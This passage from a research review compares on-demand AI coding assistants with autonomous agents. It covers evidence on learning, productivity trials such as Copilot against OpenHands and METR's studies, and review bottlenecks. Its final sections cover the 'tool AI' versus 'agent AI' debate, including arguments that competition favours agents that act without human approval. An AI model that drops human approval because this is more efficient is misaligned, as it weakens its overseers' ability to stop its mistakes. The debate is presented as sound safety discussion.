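Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the task, and Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) followed students for two days. Students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, compared with 69% for those without, but remembered less of the material at the end of the session (41% against 53%). Two days later, the memory scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups had forgotten very little, so the students with AI seem to have learned less during the session.

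Longer studies have found similar results. In an experiment by Barcaui, included in Fan's review, people who studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days than people who studied traditionally.

The Decoder describes an observational study of about 26,000 students over a much longer period. Six months after students began to use AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams, a fall of 18 to 24%, took about two years to appear. The students reported when they had started using AI, and the estimate assumes that they would otherwise have developed like students who hadn't. If students tend to turn to AI when they are already losing interest in school, the figures exaggerate the harm.

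### Does having to ask improve judgement?

Even if having to ask for advice doesn't build skill, it might improve the decision at hand by giving the user a chance to think before automation bias sets in. Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea in 2021 with "cognitive forcing functions", designs that push people to think for themselves before they rely on an AI's recommendation. In one version, people saw the recommendation only if they asked for it. Lu, Wang and Yin note in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) that such designs significantly reduce over-reliance (accepting the AI's mistakes) but can increase under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

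Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off with second opinions. Their participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI's verdict on the screen. In two experiments with 944 people in total, some participants also saw a second opinion on every review. Those participants accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes but rejected more of its correct verdicts, and overall they were no more accurate. The result was the same whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

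Lu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 336 people in which some could request second opinions. Across everyone who had this option, the results were much the same as before, except that second opinions no longer slowed decisions. People who made at least one request accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than similar people who had no second opinions, without rejecting more of its correct verdicts. But this happened only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often.

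The benefit is small and conditional, and it appears only in the self-selected group who asked. Participants could also see the AI's verdict from the start, so they were requesting a check on advice they already had. The nearest equivalent for our programmer would be to ask a colleague about a proposal that looks odd. She would first have to notice that it looks odd, which is hard without much practice.

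### What else the user has to keep

Fan distinguishes between how developers set up an assistant and how the thinking is divided once someone uses it. The thinking includes planning, producing the work, monitoring it, checking it and correcting it. An on-demand design reserves only the planning for the user, and she can hand over the rest to the assistant one request at a time. If our programmer plans a new checkout page and asks the assistant to write every function, she will get plenty of practice at planning but hardly any at debugging. This may suit her if she already debugs well, but not if she is still learning to.

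Who holds the plan therefore matters, but so do what the user asks for and whether they try first. The evidence for this is consistent but incomplete. In the studies that Fan reviews, researchers randomly assigned people to different tools, but never to different ways of dividing the thinking with the tool.

Users may intend to do their own thinking and still leave it to the assistant. In *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), only 11.8% of adolescents about to use an AI tutor said they wanted it to just give them the final solutions, while 82.9% wanted step-by-step examples. The chess players also showed restraint at first but didn't keep it up.

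None of these experiments on learning compared an on-demand assistant with an autonomous agent. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compared an agent that edits the user's code with a chatbot that leaves the writing to the user, but students had to prompt both, and the tests covered their understanding of their own code, not new skills. Someone using an autonomous agent probably gets less practice, but could still learn something by asking the agent about its finished work, as two of Shen and Tamkin's engineers did with code they hadn't written.

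## Does the user get less done than with an autonomous agent?

In programming, the field with the most evidence, users probably do get less done with an on-demand assistant than with an agent. In a small experiment in 2025, students solved more than twice as many tasks with an agent. Studies of working programmers suggest that much of this advantage disappears before the software reaches its users, because people still have to review and release the agent's code.

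Most productivity studies can't answer this question because they compare people who have AI with people who don't. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) traces the best-known early figure, that GitHub Copilot made programmers 55% faster, to GitHub's own test of 95 developers building a small web server. A later field experiment at three organisations found an effect about half as large. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that randomised field experiments on programmers make the same comparison between having AI and not having it.

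### Copilot against OpenHands

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a copilot with an autonomous agent. In April and May 2025, the researchers recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Three-quarters had at least three years' professional programming experience. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order.

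Each student used both tools on one of three kinds of task. Some students collected and analysed data from the web, for example on home sales in a town in Hawaii. Others added a feature to a charting library, such as a dark mode, and the rest fixed a bug in a real project. For the data and bug tasks, the researchers chose problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone, so that a person's help might matter.

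| Result | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User's own time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| The same, including the agent's running time | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. But the comparison of times is much less certain than the comparison of success rates, because the times cover only correct solutions. Five of the 20 students (25%) succeeded with Copilot. More succeeded with OpenHands, and they solved a different mix of tasks. For instance, nobody finished either of the data tasks with Copilot.

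Much of the saving came from chores. With Copilot, students had to install the right version of Python and the packages the project needed, which took one of them about eight minutes. They also ran the code themselves and reported any errors to the assistant. OpenHands did most of this without being asked. An on-demand assistant could do some of it too if it had permission to run commands and the user asked it to set up the project. Part of the gap may therefore be due to the tools each system could use rather than who held the plan.

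### What happens while the agent works

OpenHands worked alone for an average of about 15 minutes per correct solution, and one student complained of "just kind of sitting there". Chen and colleagues measured students' own time from the agent's last action before each message to its first action afterwards. This includes reading the results and writing the next instruction, but not watching the agent work.

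If a user does nothing else during those 15 minutes, the agent takes her slightly longer than Copilot. She only has to use about three of them productively to break even, and if she can use half, the task takes about 20 minutes of her time instead of 25. But switching between tasks also takes effort, and the experiment didn't measure what people could get done in the gaps.

The programmer with the online shop could answer customers' emails while an agent fixes her checkout page. Designing a new database would be harder, because she would have to recall where she was after each interruption from the agent. The agent's advantage therefore depends partly on whether she has other work that is easy to interrupt.

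### Why the students preferred Copilot

The students agreed that OpenHands let them do things they couldn't do before, and that it took less mental effort. Their ratings of the two tools didn't differ significantly for speed, satisfaction or staying focused. A majority (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better, although the ratings on this question fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). They tended to prefer to keep using Copilot in the future.

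Habit may explain some of this, since the students all used Copilot regularly and had only just met OpenHands. But some had more specific reasons. One hadn't expected OpenHands to create ten files with more than 1,000 lines each. Another said that Copilot's bad code and errors had helped them understand the changes, which fits the evidence that people learn by fixing mistakes.

Nobody had to maintain the code after this experiment, so understanding it had little value. But a programmer who has to repair her shop's checkout page six months later may save time if she understood the code when it was written. The experiment could therefore have overstated how much more useful work the agent's users got done.

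### How far the result applies

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one product of each kind and that the students were new to agents. OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Copilot users could choose between that model and three others, including GPT-4o. These models are now old. Newer ones should improve both designs but may help agents more, because the user of an on-demand assistant still has to decide on each step and ask for it.

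Three of the four authors were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, so they had an interest in the agent doing well. But they reported the unflattering ratings and warned against adopting existing agents immediately.

The students also had very little to plan, because the researchers had already written the task descriptions and most students pasted them into whichever tool they were using. A user who makes her own plan can use knowledge about the goal that nobody has written down, but the students had almost no chance to do so in this experiment. According to the appendix, Copilot's chat panel also included an agent mode, so the experiment didn't fully separate copilot-style assistance from autonomous agents, although students using Copilot always ran the code themselves.

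### METR's trial and its troubled follow-up

The most widely discussed trial of AI and programming found that AI slowed developers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

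Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

This doesn't show that on-demand assistants slow people down, or that agents do, because the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with both a chat assistant and an agent, and could choose freely between them. They also knew their projects unusually well and had to meet high standards for code. Becker and colleagues say many of the likely causes of the slowdown are specific to this setting.

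The gap between what people believed and what happened is more relevant here. If experienced developers can be wrong about whether a tool sped up or slowed down their own work, surveys in which people say an agent doubled their output are weak evidence. The same doubt applies to the students' opinions about which tool was faster, but not to the measured times and success rates.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it published the raw results and explained why it didn't trust them (METR, 2026).

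| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks AI helps with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to accept a ban on AI.

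Some developers also couldn't say how long each task had taken them, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

### From more code to more software

Even an accurate count of finished tasks doesn't show whether anyone gets more or better software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at several stages, from lines of code to releases (versions packaged for people to use). They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

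Their three types of tool roughly match the distinction between on-demand assistants and agents. Autocomplete is an on-demand assistant. Interactive agents write and run code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone until they have a result to submit. Interactive agents also choose many of their own steps, so they belong mostly with the agents even though a person supervises them closely.

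| Change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

The last column counts only work that the agents submitted themselves, which adds to the gains from interactive agents. Autonomous agents couldn't publish a release on their own, so Demirer and colleagues report no figure for that stage.

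Interactive agents seem to increase lines of code by more than three times as much as autocomplete does, but they increase releases by only about twice as much. Both effects on releases are small, at 10% for autocomplete and 20% for interactive agents, and the difference is only just large enough to be unlikely to result from chance. The effect of interactive agents also varies a lot between products. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex.

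These figures don't isolate the effect of the design. The autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so the agents used much better models. The people also differed, and developers often take up a new tool when they are about to do more work anyway. When Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, they found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Their output data cover only public projects, so they leave out most software that companies write for themselves.

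### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines material from the stage before with human effort. A pull request needs code, for example, but it also needs someone to decide that the code is ready. If the amount of material grows by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of:

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

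Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the stage depends on having more material, and ρ depends on how easily extra material can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate that it replaces effort poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

Suppose θ is 0.5, an invented value. The next stage produces 21% more if an on-demand assistant helps a programmer write twice as much code as before, and 26% more if an agent writes ten times as much as before. The agent's user has five times as much code as the assistant's user but gets only about 4% more through the next stage. Even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26%, because someone still has to do the rest of the work.

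The example probably understates the agent's advantage, because it keeps human effort fixed. A programmer who no longer writes code can spend that time reviewing it. An agent can also help with the later stages, for instance by preparing the pull request. But unless the agent takes over those stages completely, the user's pace still limits how much she can finish.

There is a further loss after the software is released. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found more new apps overall since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer to find users, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

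### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this bottleneck at one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the pull requests they merged each month. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and, later, mainly Claude Code.

By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He et al. attribute a smaller increase of about 46% to each developer's own use of AI. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

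The gain was concentrated in newer parts of the company's code. In projects created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older ones, the increase was 12% and not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which people who knew large, mature projects well got no faster.

Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and reviewers couldn't keep up. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human review comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

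Code quality didn't obviously collapse. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But these measures can miss service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, and He and colleagues say their checks don't show the value of the added code.

The study followed a company as it adopted AI. It doesn't compare the two designs, but it suggests how the comparison might change in a team. A programmer who uses an on-demand assistant looks at her code in small pieces as she works, so she has already done some of the checking when a colleague receives it. Someone who delegates the job to an agent can produce more but may leave much of the checking to her colleagues, in which case her own output rises by more than the team's.

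### The case for "tool AI"

If agents get more done, on-demand assistants may gradually disappear, however good they are in other ways. People debated a version of this question long before coding agents existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent".

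*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but doesn't pursue a goal of its own. It shows the driver a route, and she decides whether to take it. Karnofsky imagined that much more powerful AI could work the same way. It would go through the possible actions, predict their results, score them by what the user wants, and report the best one instead of carrying it out.

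A tool in this sense differs slightly from an on-demand assistant, because Google Maps makes the plan and leaves the driving to the user. It is closest to a coding assistant's plan mode. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute described such systems as "planning Oracles". A user who can't judge the plan has little control, even if she is the one who acts on it. If the system could carry out the action that it now only reports, a single line of code can also be enough to turn it into an agent.

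### Why competition may favour agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools which only inform people will be less intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than agents that act on their own. A person who has to approve and carry out every action slows the system down, so a company that removes this step can outcompete one that keeps it. He also expected agents to become more capable, because a system that can act can also learn which actions help it learn.

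*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that today's companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

The Copilot and OpenHands experiment supports Branwen's claim about efficiency. With the agent, users spent half as much of their own time and solved more tasks, even though the agent couldn't solve some of those tasks alone. METR's difficulty in finding people to work without AI shows that demand for these tools has become strong, but it doesn't show that people wanted agents in particular. Microsoft and Anthropic have also moved their products and default settings towards agents, which fits Branwen's prediction.

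The evidence for greater economic value is weaker. In Demirer and colleagues' data, most of the extra code never becomes a release, and the new apps haven't increased total use. If human judgement limits output, an agent that writes code faster adds much less value than its speed suggests. The students' preference for Copilot also shows that people don't always choose the tool they get more done with.

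Companies could come to prefer agents even if agents add little value, because they often choose tools by what they can easily count. The company that He and colleagues studied set its target in merged pull requests, and that number doubled. If it had measured how much customers gained from each new feature, the result might have been less impressive or taken years to find out. An on-demand assistant whose users write less code but understand it better would look worse when measured by merged pull requests, regardless of how much customers gained.

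These figures don't measure safety, which was Karnofsky's main concern. He could accept that agents are faster and still prefer tools because a tool's mistakes are easier to stop. Branwen thought the advantages of agents would make it hard to get everyone to do without them, but he wasn't claiming that agents are safer.

The need for human review now limits how much of agents' code becomes finished software. If automated review proves as good, agents could finish much more, and their lead over on-demand assistants would grow. The stable rate of reversed changes at He and colleagues' company is slight evidence that it can be. But if hidden faults turn up later, companies may spend the time they saved on reviews making repairs.

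Competition is also unlikely to remove the on-demand design completely, because one product can offer both on-demand help and an autonomous agent. A coding tool that already has an agent can keep a question mode with little extra work. Branwen's argument is therefore better support for the claim that on-demand help will stop being the normal way of working than for the claim that it will disappear.
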